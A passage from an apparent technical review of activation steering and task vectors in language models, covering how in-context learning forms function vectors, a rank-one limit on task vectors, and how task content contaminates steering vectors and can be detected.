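| No demonstrations, no correction | 73.5% |
| Fixed part only | 72.8% |
| Input-dependent part only | 80.6% |
| Both parts | 80.7% |
| Demonstrations in the prompt | 78.6% |

The fixed part is the average change that demonstrations make to the attention output, so it closely resembles an ordinary steering vector. It raised accuracy from 62.0% to 68.7% on TREC, which asks for the type of a question, but lowered it from 67.9% to 58.2% on CB, a small test of textual inference. The input-dependent part entered just as late and outperformed demonstrations in the prompt, so late entry did not prevent good results here. The fixed part apparently did worse because it was the same for every input.

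Some of the gain may come from greater capacity, because the input-dependent part is a whole matrix in each layer while the fixed part is one vector. A constant vector can still help on such tests. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, Woo and colleagues found that function vectors raised average accuracy from 82.2% to 85.0%, while Attention-Patching reached 87.3%. They fitted each correction to its own task, so these figures don't show whether the corrections transfer to other tasks.

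### Does in-context learning work by directing attention?

*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best test of the third step. It examines how a prompt with demonstrations produces its function vector, using single prompts of three, five or ten demonstrations in models from the Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families.

They start from the finding that demonstrations contribute almost additively. For each demonstration, they blocked the last token's attention to all the others and extracted a function vector. A weighted sum of these vectors came very close to the full prompt's function vector, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 (1 would mean the same direction). The weights were the same for a whole batch of prompts. Attention then matters because it affects how much each demonstration counts.

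Wang and colleagues tested whether attention favours useful demonstrations, using prompts in which two thirds of the demonstrations were ambiguous. In a past-tense task, "let → let" could mean "give the past tense" or "copy the word", whereas "make → made" rules out copying. They ran each prompt normally and also with attention between demonstrations blocked, so that no demonstration could receive information from an earlier one. In past-tense prompts with ten demonstrations, three of them clear, the clear ones received 32% of the attention that went to demonstrations in the blocked run, roughly their share by number, and 61% in the normal run.

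The exchange between demonstrations could improve the function vector in two ways: by changing queries and keys, and so which demonstrations get weight, or by changing values, and so what each one contributes. Wang and colleagues recorded queries, keys and values in both runs and combined them in all four ways. They scored each resulting function vector by its accuracy when added to prompts without demonstrations. Write F(q, v) for this accuracy, where q is 1 if queries and keys come from the normal run and 0 if they come from the blocked run, and v is the same for values. The share due to routing is

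½ [F(1,0) − F(0,0)] + ½ [F(1,1) − F(0,1)]

Routing's share of the gain is the improvement from using normal queries and keys, averaged over the two possible sets of values. This is a Shapley value, a standard way of dividing a joint gain. For example, if the accuracies were F(0,0) = 40%, F(1,0) = 60%, F(0,1) = 45% and F(1,1) = 70%, routing would account for 22.5 of the 30 percentage points gained and values for 7.5.

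Routing usually contributed more than values, and its contribution was more consistently positive. Changes to the values helped in some tasks and hurt in others. This supports Li and colleagues to a fair degree, but the decomposition covers only what demonstrations gain from one another, and the tasks are short word mappings. When no demonstration was ambiguous, attention mostly favored recent demonstrations, and the exchange between demonstrations mainly spread it more evenly.

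In most of the ambiguous tasks, replacing the query word changed how much attention the demonstrations got in total, but had less effect on which ones got the most. Capitalisation was the exception. A fixed shift can produce something close to this preference for the same tokens regardless of the query word, which weakens the inference from the preceding evidence to the conclusion about shifts.

A prompt for implicit in-context learning contains no demonstrations, so the model has none to favour. The model selected among demonstrations earlier, in the runs from which the researcher extracted the vector, and the vector carries the result of that routing. A fixed vector could therefore pass on much of what the routing achieved, even though in-context learning depends on routing.

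### Changing an answer and changing a state

Good results alone don't show that a vector puts the model into the state that demonstrations would produce. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested this directly in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* They began with a task where they knew what the model should compute at every step.

The task uses two small mathematical systems, Q8 and D8, each with eight elements. The elements of Q8 are 1, i, j, k and their negatives. Multiplying i by j gives k, but multiplying j by i gives −k. After a series of multiplications, the letter depends only on which elements were multiplied, while the sign also depends on their order. D8 consists of the rotations and reflections of a square, and order matters there in a similar way. Shih and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write the current element after each multiplication,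 with one token for the letter and one for the sign (or their equivalents in D8).

The researchers then changed the sign inside the model without changing the written text. At the token where the model had just written the sign, they added a difference of averages to the residual stream, confined to 16 directions. If the model computes from this internal value, its next sign should be the one that the next move yields from the altered state. The model gave that sign in 80% of cases for Q8 and 91% for D8, compared with about 2% after edits of the same kind in other directions. When the researchers changed the next move, the model's prediction changed to match. The same edit had no such effect in models that had learned to give only the final answer.

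Adding a vector to the residual stream can redirect a computation, and its effect can depend on the rest of the input. For Q8, a single attention connection in layer 22 carried 94% of the effect from the edited token to the prediction. The edit worked by changing the information that this existing connection carried. However, the edit was not a fixed shift, because turning plus into minus and turning minus into plus take opposite additions, so the researchers had to know the current sign.

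Function vectors had a similar effect but worked differently. On Q8, a function vector built for the task produced the intended next state in 64% of new cases, although at most 13% of its squared length lay in the 16 directions that hold the sign.

Shih and colleagues went on to two ordinary word tasks, past tense in Qwen and translation into Spanish in Llama. They took prompts with shuffled answers and tried to restore the right behaviour by editing the last token. The yardstick was to replace its state with the one from the correct prompt, at the chosen layer and at every later one, which made the model prefer the right answer on all 64 test prompts. The table gives the other edits' effect on that preference as a share of this gain:

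| Edit at the last token, one layer only | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| State from the correct prompt (one-block patch) | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Function vector at its usual strength | 54% | 82% |
| Function vector scaled down to the natural difference | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Function vector of another task, at the usual strength | 67% | −3% |

The "natural difference" is the distance between the states from the correct prompt and the shuffled prompt. At their usual strength, the function vectors were 77 times as long as this distance in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. In Qwen, the vector for a different task worked at least as well as the right one, so much of the effect wasn't specific to the task.

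The one-block patch failed, although Hendel and colleagues also replaced one state in one layer with their original task vectors and kept most of the accuracy. The choice of layer probably explains the difference. Shih and colleagues edited layers 7 and 8, where adding a function vector worked best. The heads whose outputs make up those vectors sit in later layers, so even in the correct prompt the last token has not yet received their output. The patch therefore copied a state that contained little information about the task. The experiment does show that an early function vector creates a state the model doesn't normally reach at that layer.

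In the cancellation test, Shih and colleagues added the vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one, leaving in place whatever the layers in between had computed from it. If those layers had converted the vector into a separate task state, the effect should have survived the subtraction. For all fourteen vectors tested, across four word tasks, the task-specific effect disappeared unless the subtraction came late in the model, at layers 22 to 24 of 28 in Qwen and 18 to 25 of 32 in Llama. By those depths, comparison vectors were also affecting the answers. The vector therefore seems to act by staying in the residual stream, where successive layers take it as input. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that it only corrects the output after the answer has been determined, though the test doesn't show what the later layers do with it.

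A further experiment showed a limitation of keeping the vector fixed. The model had to answer with one of two arbitrary labels, and the prompt specified which label meant the correct answer. When the researchers swapped the labels, the unsteered Qwen model followed the new assignment in 93% of cases and Llama in 70%. But part of the steering vector's effect stayed with the same literal label instead of following the swap.

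### Where the tie to one task comes from

An additive shift biases attention in every later layer it reaches and changes the information that existing routes carry, so Li and colleagues' claim that it cannot control the flow of information is too strong. They are right that it cannot apply a different correction to each query at the point where it is added.

The first three steps don't establish that a shift stays tied to one task, because they include no premise about where v came from. A researcher could average the effect of demonstrations over fifty different tasks and add the result after attention, at the same strength for every input. That vector would be post hoc and constant without belonging to any one task. Conversely, a correction to the attention logits could be just as task-specific if someone fitted it to antonyms alone. The conclusion also requires that the vector come from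 examples of a single task. Li and colleagues mention that researchers typically build shift vectors this way, but only as background.

The proposed alternative, In-Context Routing, acts on the logits, adapts to the input and draws on several tasks, so we couldn't tell from a better score which of these changes was responsible. The stated reason for pooling tasks is that what is specific to each task averages out while what they share accumulates. The same reasoning would apply to a steering vector pooled across tasks.

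The antonym vector is useful on "big →" because it supplies information the prompt lacks, that the task is antonyms. Pooling fifty tasks into one average vector removes that information, and a vector that is the same for every input cannot add it back when needed. Such a vector could at most strengthen the model's use of any clues to the task in the prompt, and "big →" contains none.

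## How much of a task one vector can hold

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) conjecture in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* that a task vector injected into a prompt without demonstrations acts as a single demonstration, formed as a weighted sum of the demonstrations used to make the vector. If this Linear Combination Conjecture holds, a vector made from ten antonym pairs helps the model about as much as one blended pair would, and a model can do some tasks from ten examples that it can't do from any single vector.

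The conjecture is that the vector forms as a weighted sum and that later layers use it as one demonstration. The ICLR 2026 version of *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* renames the conjecture "Task Vectors as Representative Demonstrations" and describes the vector only as "distilled" from the demonstrations. This is odd, because the weighted sum has better support than the claim about later layers.

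### How the vector forms

Dong and colleagues derived the conjecture from a simplified model with linear attention, which omits the softmax and uses the query-key products directly as weights. The model's task is linear regression. Each input x is a list of d numbers, and the answer is y = Wx, where W is a d × d matrix. Every prompt has a new random W, which the model must infer from the demonstrations.

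Earlier theoretical work had shown that one layer of linear attention can carry out one step of gradient descent, the standard way of fitting a matrix to data by reducing the error bit by bit. Starting from zero, one step gives the estimate

W' = y₁x₁ᵀ + y₂x₂ᵀ + … + yₙxₙᵀ

up to a constant factor. Here yxᵀ is the matrix that holds the product of every entry of y with every entry of x. For a query q, the estimated answer is (x₁ · q)y₁ + … + (xₙ · q)yₙ, so each demonstration contributes its answer in proportion to how well its input matches the query.

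To imitate prompts like "hot → cold", Dong and colleagues spread each demonstration over three tokens: the input, an empty token for the arrow, and the answer. In the solution they describe, the first layer joins each input to its answer. It also fills the arrow tokens with weighted sums over all the demonstrations:

x̄ = β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ and ȳ = β₁y₁ + … + βₙyₙ

The pair (x̄, ȳ) at the last arrow is the task vector, up to a constant factor on each half. The weights β depend on the positions of the demonstrations, not their content. Dong and colleagues proved that the training loss is flat at such solutions, so training can end there. The weights of the models they trained closely matched these solutions.

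### Why one demonstration is not enough

When the researcher puts this vector into a prompt that contains only a query, the model has one demonstration to work from, with input x̄ and answer ȳ. Its estimate is

W' = ȳx̄ᵀ

With two equally weighted demonstrations, the full prompt gives y₁x₁ᵀ + y₂x₂ᵀ, while the vector gives (y₁ + y₂)(x₁ + x₂)ᵀ. The vector's product also contains y₁x₂ᵀ and y₂x₁ᵀ, which pair each answer with the other input as strongly as with its own, so the estimate no longer distinguishes which answer belongs to which input.

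For any query q, the output is now (x̄ · q)ȳ, a multiple of the same ȳ. A matrix whose outputs all lie along one line has rank one. To turn the output into a word, the model scores each possible answer a:

score = (x̄ · q)(ȳ · a)

The model picks the answer with the largest ȳ · a when x̄ · q is positive, and the one with the smallest when it is negative. At zero, all the answers tie. The model can therefore give only two different answers across all queries.

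This is too few for a permutation of three items, such as naming the move that beats a given move in rock, paper, scissors (rock → paper, paper → scissors, scissors → rock). Suppose ȳ · a is 0.1 for rock, 0.9 for paper and −0.5 for scissors.

| Query | x̄ · q | Score of rock | Score of paper | Score of scissors | Top answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rock | 2 | 0.2 | 1.8 | −1.0 | paper | paper |
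| paper | −1 | −0.1 | −0.9 | 0.5 | scissors | scissors |
| scissors | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.5 | paper | rock |

"Rock" has the middle value of ȳ · a, so it can never be the top prediction. With other numbers, a different item would fail instead. In general, if every input has a different answer, a rank-one predictor gets at most two of them right.

In a related result, Dong and colleagues proved that W' can swap two vectors exactly only if they are identical or exact opposites. Suppose W' turns the vector for "hot" into the vector for "cold" and vice versa. Both vectors are then outputs of W', so they lie on the line through ȳ, and cold = s · hot for some number s. Applying W' twice must return the original vector, so s² = 1 and s is either 1 or −1.

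A model that only has to pick the top-scoring word doesn't need an exact swap. With hot = (1, 0), cold = (0, 1), x̄ = (1, −1) and ȳ = (−1, 1), the query "hot" gives (−1, 1), which favours "cold", and the query "cold" gives (1, −1), which favours "hot". One pair can swap the two words because the output changes sign with the query. The limit starts to affect which word the model picks when a task has three or more answers.

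Dong and colleagues also tested task vectors in their small linear models, where a vector did about as well as one written demonstration. They drew only rank-one matrices W for that test, so it could not show the limit.

### Two-way tasks in real models

They looked for the limit in real models with what they call bijection tasks, which mix a mapping with its inverse. A prompt might read "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", where the right continuation is "d". The model was Llama-7B, an early open model from Meta, and each prompt had ten demonstrations. Each cell gives accuracy in percent, with the demonstrations in the prompt first and with the task vector second:

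| Task | One way | Reverse | Both mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower case, upper case | 100 / 91 | 100 / 99 | 100 / 55 |
| English, French | 83 / 84 | 82 / 70 | 54 / 35 |
| English, Italian | 84 / 78 | 82 / 74 | 70 / 47 |
| English, Spanish | 92 / 88 | 89 / 75 | 64 / 43 |
| Present, "-ing" form | 99 / 95 | 100 / 97 | 80 / 41 |
| Present, past | 98 / 91 | 99 / 96 | 52 / 33 |
| Present, past participle | 82 / 82 | 94 / 65 | 55 / 33 |
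| Singular, plural | 88 / 78 | 94 / 89 | 76 / 51 |

Mixing the directions lowers average accuracy from 92% to 69% with demonstrations, and from 84.5% to 42% with vectors. Letter case shows the difference between the two methods most clearly because demonstrations still work perfectly there. With the vector, the model tends to give the right letter but doesn't reliably put it in the right case.

Two tasks that work in both directions were exceptions. Copying a letter reached 98% with the vector and 100% with demonstrations, and antonyms reached 73% and 83%. Dong and colleagues match these tasks to the two cases their proof allows, identical vectors for copying and opposite vectors for antonyms. But the proof covers only a single pair, and a matrix that copies every letter or reverses every adjective needs a rank far above one. A rank-one predictor would copy at most two letters of the alphabet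 correctly.

The same counting argument applies to the one-way tasks. Capitalizing the 26 lower-case letters requires 26 different answers, and the theory, taken literally, allows only two of them to be correct, but the vector got 91% right. The rank-one limit thus predicts failure on nearly every task in the table, including the many on which vectors work well, so something other than the vector must be supplying most of the mapping.

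### Adding more vectors

If one vector is one demonstration, several vectors should hold more of a task. Dong and colleagues tested this in prompts that already contained one to four written demonstrations. The standard method replaces the state at the last arrow only. Their variant replaces the state at every arrow, each with a vector from a different ten-example prompt. On the two-way tasks, the 13-billion-parameter Llama gave these accuracies:

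| Written demonstrations | No vector | Vector at the last arrow | Vector at every arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.8% | 60.4% | 61.8% |
| 2 | 56.5% | 62.4% | 64.5% |
| 3 | 62.2% | 66.5% | 68.1% |
| 4 | 67.2% | 70.4% | 72.5% |

The extra vectors added 1.3 to 2.1 points here and less than one point in Pythia-12B, another open model. Repeated trials typically varied by one or two points. Across all task types in Llama, the average with four demonstrations rose from 84.7% to 85.6%. On translation, the extra vectors made results slightly worse in three of the four settings.

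Dong and colleagues attribute the small gains to the direction of attention. In a real language model, only the last arrow can draw on the whole prompt, so the model relies on it most. This explanation may be right, but the small gains are also weak support for the rank limit. Under the theory, each added vector can raise the rank by one, which should greatly help two-way tasks. With a vector at the last arrow, adding one written demonstration did raise accuracy on these tasks, from 50.7% to 60.4%.

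### Selecting a mapping the model already has

The main objection to the conjecture is that a real model has stored country–capital pairs, translations and verb forms in its weights. A vector then doesn't have to contain the mapping and only has to select it. The idea fits into one line:

W(v) = c₁(v)M₁ + c₂(v)M₂ + …

Each M is a stored mapping of any rank, and the vector v determines the numbers c, which set how strongly each mapping applies. A vector that switches on "capital of" and little else would work for every country the model knows. This would also fit the finding, discussed later, that steering works best on tasks the model can already do without examples.

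This account explains the letter-case errors better than the rank limit does. A prompt that mixes both directions would produce a vector that switches on "make upper case" and "make lower case" about equally. For the query "a", one mapping gives "A" and the other leaves "a" as it is. The model would then output the right letter in a random case, so its accuracy would be about 50%, close to the observed 55%. A rank-one predictor would give the same one or two letters for every query. Antonyms avoid this conflict between mappings because "opposite of" is a single stored mapping that already runs both ways. For the mixed tasks, an intervention that changes with the input could switch on a different mapping for each query, which a fixed vector cannot do.

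Selection also takes little information. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) studied small models trained to predict sequences from K random processes. A model that has memorised these processes computes a compact vector that identifies the current one. Over training, the vector's information about the process approaches log₂K bits. Ten bits are enough to pick one process out of 1,024, however complicated they are.

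There is some evidence for this division in larger models. *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Han et al., 2025) describes models as learning to encode the task separately and to apply a procedure that depends on this encoding. In Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models with up to 70 billion parameters, the quality of the encoding predicted how well in-context learning worked.

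A direct test needs a permutation that the model knows and that has more than two items. *The imposters among us*, a forum post, tests the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on moving a month forward by k places, where k is fixed for each task. A rank-one predictor could get at most two of the twelve months right, or 17%. With function vectors made from examples covering all twelve months, the share of correct answers was 35 percentage points higher than the share that gave a neighbouring month instead, averaged over nine values of k. At least 35% of the answers were therefore correct, which is twice the rank-one limit.

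When the examples came from only four months, the vectors stopped performing the intended shift. In the worst set, the steered model named a neighbour of the queried month 95% of the time, regardless of k. The unsteered model could still do the intended task when given the same kind of examples in the prompt, even for months missing from those examples. The post suggests that so few distinct months leave the task ambiguous, and that "neighbouring month" is the closest familiar alternative. We would expect this result if the vector selects among familiar mappings, but the evidence comes from only one model and one family of tasks.

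### What the theory still predicts

The limit can still matter where the model has no stored mapping. Suppose a prompt defines a new code: lamp → river, river → spoon, spoon → lamp. No model has learned this code in training, so a vector made from the prompt has to carry the pairings. If later layers use that vector as one demonstration, the model must get at least one of the three words wrong, even though the written examples would be enough for all three. Dong and colleagues did not run such a test. All 33 of their tasks use words, facts or letters that appear in a language model's training data, and both accounts predict failure on the two-way tasks.

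Even for new tasks, the limit comes from how later layers use the vector, not from its size. A vector with thousands of numbers has ample room for three word pairs. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026) trained small transformers on tasks such as predicting the rolls of a biased die. For dice from training, the hidden state was a mixture of stored task vectors, weighted by how probable each die was given the rolls so far. For new dice, the models could often generalise by using statistics of the context, which they held in directions nearly perpendicular to the stored vectors. This ability appeared only after training on enough different tasks. A hidden state can evidently hold a new task that a few numbers summarise, such as the frequencies of a die's six faces, but an arbitrary code has no such summary.

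The linear theory does not apply equally well to real models for both of the conjecture's claims. The evidence is good for the weighted sum. As described earlier, Wang and colleagues closely reconstructed function vectors from the contributions of single demonstrations, and injecting these reconstructions recovered most of the original vectors' effect on accuracy. Dong and colleagues found that, just before the layer where injection works best, the last arrow in a real model draws broadly on the answers in the prompt. They also found that later demonstrations influence the vector more, as a version of their theory with left-to-right attention predicts.

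The theory's account of the arrow token is less secure. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, trained small transformers with ordinary attention on linear regression. When each answer directly followed its input, the state at the answer tokens worked as a task vector, with an error of about 0.25 compared with 1.2 for random predictions. When they put an extra token between input and answer, where an arrow would go, they found no sign of a task vector. They suspect that large language models use the arrow because they have already learned its meaning, whereas a model trained only on numbers has not. The answers in these experiments were single numbers, for which W always has rank one, so the results don't test the rank limit.

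*Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2026) reports that the effect of task vectors passes through real transformers largely linearly, with later layers mostly rotating vectors added early and rescaling those added late. The formula for W(v) is also linear in the vector if the numbers c are, yet the mappings it selects can have any rank. Linearity in the vector therefore doesn't limit how many different answers the model can give, so this finding doesn't by itself support the linear theory.

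*One Task Vector is not Enough* (Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina, 2026) studied 3,096 tasks on Llama 3 8B and found that complex tasks rely on several vectors, each specific to a subtask. If so, a vector read from one position would miss parts of the task that the model represents elsewhere, even if later layers could use everything the vector contained.

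## How task content gets into a vector and how to detect it

Task content is the part of a vector that reflects the task, labels or format of the examples it came from, rather than the behaviour it is meant to produce. For example, a researcher might make an honesty vector from questions like "Is the sky often blue?", where "Yes" is the honest answer. The vector may contain honesty, but it may also contain a preference for the word "Yes".

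What counts as task content depends on the vector's purpose. "Give the opposite" is the intended behaviour in a function vector for antonyms, but it would be task content in a vector meant to improve in-context learning on any task. Sometimes intended behaviour and task content are hard to tell apart. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) points out that instructions to take risks in a particular task may also carry a cue such as "choose larger quantities". That cue may be part of what the researcher wants in that task but have nothing to do with risk in another.

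Format content is the part of task content that comes from layout, such as the arrow in "big →" or the letters A and B. It has its own name because changing only the layout can reveal it. Noise is whatever would change with another sample of the same kind of examples.

Side effects are changes in behaviours the researcher wasn't trying to change. Task content in a vector can cause them, but they can also occur without it if the model uses the same direction for two behaviours. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) cites a happiness vector that made a model comply with harmful requests. We can't tell from such a result alone whether the cause was task content or a shared direction.

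### What subtraction leaves behind

The difference between the two recorded states of a contrasting pair has three parts:

dᵢ = b + t + eᵢ

Here b is the intended behaviour, t is everything else that differs in the same way in every pair, and eᵢ is the noise specific to pair i. Averaging over N independent pairs shrinks the noise in proportion to 1/√N, so quadrupling the number of pairs halves it. Averaging does not shrink t, so researchers have to keep it small when designing the pairs.

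Contrastive activation addition subtracts the activations for one answer from those for the opposite answer to the same question. Most of the question's topic cancels because both sides share it, and balancing the answer letters across the two sides cancels the difference between the letters. A plain average of hidden states has no negative side to subtract, so none of this content cancels.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how quickly the noise shrinks as the number of pairs grows. For each of 36 behaviours, he compared vectors made from small random subsets of pairs with the vector made from all 500. For most behaviours, the cosine similarity exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. (These figures are slightly inflated because the subsets came from the same 500 pairs.) The high similarity shows only that the noise is small.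 The vector may still contain t, which the comparison can't detect because t is the same in every subset.

Hiramatsu and colleagues studied a vector built from positive and negative examples that were not matched. They used unsafe prompt-response pairs from a safety dataset as the positive set and safe ones as the negative set, then took the difference between the two sets' average activations. To find out what the vector contained, they matched each positive activation with a similar negative one and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a list of directions and rewrites each input as a weighted sum of a few of them.

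Some of the directions in the "unsafe" vector were related to refusing requests, which is nearly the opposite of what one would expect. Removing them changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way, so they contributed to the vector's effect. They were plausibly there because dangerous requests were more common on the unsafe side, and a chat model represents grounds for refusing such requests when it reads them. If so, using the same requests on both sides would have cancelled much of this refusal content.

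### A vector that works backwards

This example again uses a residual stream with three numbers. Axis 1 represents the intended behaviour, axis 2 represents task content and axis 3 represents noise. A researcher makes a vector from task A and gets (1, 2, 0).

This example assumes that each task has its own fixed readout vector, and that the later layers respond to a shift in proportion to its dot product with that vector. Task A has the readout (1, 1, 0), so the behaviour and the task content both push towards the desired answer, and the effect is 1 + 2 = +3. Task B has the readout (1, −1, 0), so the behaviour still pushes towards the desired answer but the content from task A pushes away from it, and the effect is 1 − 2 = −1. In the honesty case, task B might be a set of questions whose honest answer is "No".

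Steering now works backwards on task B, and raising the strength makes it worse. At α = 2 the effect is −2.

Suppose the researcher also makes a vector from a task C and gets (1, −2, 0). The average of the two vectors is (1, 0, 0):

| Vector | Effect on task A | Effect on task B |
|---|---|---|
| From task A: (1, 2, 0) | +3 | −1 |
| From task C: (1, −2, 0) | −1 | +3 |
| Average: (1, 0, 0) | +1 | +1 |

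The average helps on both tasks but loses two thirds of the effect on task A, so a researcher who tests only on task A would prefer the contaminated vector. In-distribution tests can favor vectors that carry task content, and so can any procedure that picks a layer or strength by its score on the original task.

### When pooling removes task content

Li and colleagues give a mathematical account of why pooling several tasks should work. It concerns the queries and keys that their own method uses, but the reasoning carries over to steering vectors. They describe the vectors from one domain d by a covariance matrix, which records how much the vectors vary in each direction:

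Σ(d) = S Λ Sᵀ + B(d) Γ(d) B(d)ᵀ + σ²I

S holds the directions that all domains share, and Λ says how much the vectors vary along them. B(d) and Γ(d) do the same for directions that belong to domain d alone. The last term is noise of equal size in every direction. If N(d) of the N examples come from domain d, the expected covariance of the pooled data is

S Λ Sᵀ + σ²I + Σ over d of (N(d)/N) · B(d) Γ(d) B(d)ᵀ

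The shared part keeps its full strength, while each domain's own part is multiplied by that domain's share of the data. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the directions with the most variation.

Suppose the variance is 1 along a shared direction and 4 along each domain's own direction. With a single domain, the first principal component is the domain's own direction. If we pool eight equally large domains whose own directions are all perpendicular, the variance along each of those directions falls to 4/8 = 0.5, and the shared direction becomes the first component. But if all eight domains vary along the same unwanted direction, its variance stays at 4 and it remains the first component.

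Li and colleagues state this condition themselves: the domain-specific directions must be diverse and lack consistent alignment. It can fail in several ways.

One is the format that the five training datasets have in common. They cover news topics, film-review sentiment, question types and two kinds of common-sense question, but in all of them the model chooses among a few given answers. Anything the activations contain about choosing from a short list would therefore end up in the shared part, where it can't be distinguished from in-context learning in general.

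The number and balance of the domains also matter. The news dataset supplied 10,000 of the 30,000 examples, so directions specific to it keep a third of their variance, compared with a sixth for those specific to each of the other datasets. The method keeps eight directions per layer, so some of them may be specific to one dataset.

Task contents with opposite signs cancel in a plain average but not in PCA, because variance is a squared quantity. Take the vectors (1, 2, 0) and (1, −2, 0), with behaviour on axis 1 and task content on axis 2. Their average is (1, 0, 0), which is the behaviour alone. Their mean square is 1 along axis 1 and 4 along axis 2, so the first principal component would be the task content and would leave out the behaviour. Averaging works less well when the task contents are perpendicular. With eight such tasks and content of length 2 in each, the average still contains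 task content of length 2/√8, or about 0.71, beside a behaviour of length 1.

They also bound the error in the recovered directions, up to a constant factor, by

(sampling error + ρ) / gap

where ρ is what remains of the domain-specific parts and the gap is the distance in variance between the shared directions and the rest. More examples reduce the sampling error. They do nothing about ρ if they come from the same domains, and new domains reduce it only if they differ from the old ones. A further bound limits how far the recovered directions can turn when the data shift moderately. This makes the directions stable, but it doesn't show that a new task uses them.

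### Directional agreement

A researcher usually can't see which axis is behaviour and which is task content. What anyone can compute is how well the single examples agree with the vector made from them. Directional agreement is the average cosine similarity between the two:

agreement = (1/N) · Σ (dᵢ · v) / (|dᵢ| |v|)

It is 1 if all the differences point the same way and close to 0 if they are nearly perpendicular to their own average.

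For the pooled vector in the example, the differences are (1, 2, 0) and (1, −2, 0), and their average is (1, 0, 0). Each difference has length √5, so each cosine is 1/√5 and the agreement is 0.45. If the task A vector came from two pairs with differences (1, 2, 1) and (1, 2, −1), their average would be (1, 2, 0), each cosine would be 5/(√6 · √5), and the agreement would be 0.91.

The contaminated vector scores twice as high as the clean one. High agreement shows that the pairs share something, which could be b, t or both. Low agreement is a sign of noise or content that varies between pairs.

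### How well agreement predicts steering

Braun tested directional agreement in his master's thesis and, with Eickhoff and colleagues, in a shorter paper, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025). Both used contrastive activation addition on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat and 36 datasets of two-choice questions, each covering one behaviour. For example, one question in the dataset on preferring immediate rewards is a choice between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars in a week.

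Each vector came from 250 pairs and was added at layer 13. On 500 new questions per dataset, the researchers measured

m = logit(answer that shows the behaviour) − logit(other answer)

with and without steering. If steering raises m from −1 to 0.5, the effect is 1.5. If m falls, steering has worked backwards on that question, even if the model's answer stays the same.

Even on in-distribution test questions, steering had the opposite of its intended effect about a third of the time, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. A random direction should lower m about half the time, so the worst vectors did no better than chance.

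Datasets with higher agreement had larger average effects and fewer questions steered backwards, and both correlations were statistically significant. The vector lengths fit this pattern. In the most steerable datasets, a single pair's difference was about twice as long as the average of all the differences. In the least steerable ones, it was more than four times as long, because the differences largely cancelled when averaged. If all differences in a dataset had the same length, agreement would equal the inverse of this ratio, which is about 0.5 in the most steerable datasets and under 0.25 in the least steerable.

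Braun's other predictor is how well the positive and negative examples separate along the steering direction. He projects all activations onto the line through the two averages and computes

d′ = (distance between the averages) / (typical spread within each group)

If the two groups' averages lie at −1 and +1, a spread of 0.5 gives a d′ of 4, and a spread of 2 gives a d′ of 1, with heavy overlap between the groups. A higher d′ was also associated with larger effects and fewer failures.

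Linear classifiers trained on the same activations could separate the two groups almost perfectly even in the least steerable datasets, but Braun tested them on their own training data. There were only 1,000 activations with 4,096 numbers each, and with so few points in so many dimensions, a linear classifier can nearly always find a perfect split, even for random labels. The classifiers' accuracy therefore doesn't show that the behaviour is clearly represented and that the steering vector misses it.

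The comparison of prompt types is more informative about task content. Braun and colleagues made vectors from the same questions using seven types of prompt. Each type contained one or more of three ingredients: an answer already filled in, an instruction that encourages or discourages the behaviour, and five worked examples. (With none of the three, the positive and negative prompts would be identical.) Vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, depending on which two prompt types were compared. But no type steered clearly better than the others, and each shifted the model in the wrong direction on 29% to 43% of the test questions.

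Instructions and worked examples raised directional agreement without improving steering. When the prompts ended before the answer, vectors from only ten pairs were almost identical to the full vector for most datasets. If every positive prompt begins with one instruction and every negative prompt with another, the term t in the formula for dᵢ includes the difference between the two instructions. That difference is the same in every pair, so it raises agreement even if the behaviour is no better represented. Agreement can therefore help to compare behaviours under one prompt type, but it is a poor guide to choosing between prompt types.

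According to Braun, vectors that point in such different directions work about equally well because each is a different linear approximation to a behaviour that the model doesn't represent linearly. Another possible explanation is that the vectors share a small useful component and differ in their format content. If two vectors shared only a component that made up 26% of each one's length, their cosine similarity would be 0.07, the lowest value in the study.

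Braun concludes that unreliability comes mainly from how the model represents the behaviour, and that prompt design can't overcome this. The results across datasets support that conclusion, since a behaviour that was hard to steer with one prompt type was usually hard to steer with the others. The results for single questions fit it less well. If the representation were the whole explanation, the same questions should fail with every prompt type, but the correlations between prompt types were mixed, and many were negative for the type with only worked examples.

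All this evidence is correlational and comes from one model released in 2023. The test prompts also all had the same format, which may have favoured vectors made from similar prompts.

### Other predictors of success

Agreement describes only the examples, but a vector's effect also depends on what later layers do with it. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, proposes a predictor based on the logit lens, which treats a state from the middle of the model as if it were the final state and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. At each layer, Billa measures how often the top-scoring word is already the right answer, and uses the highest of these accuracies as the predictor.

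Across 24 sets of prompts, each with two possible kinds of answer, this accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest effect of steering, depending on the model. (A rank correlation of 1 would mean the two orderings are identical.) This is because later layers pass a shift on to the output roughly unchanged, so a vector works if multiplying it by the unembedding matrix gives the target word a higher score. The same multiplication is a quick way to check for task content, because it shows which words a vector promotes. For example, an honesty vector that mainly promotes "Yes" may be carrying task content.

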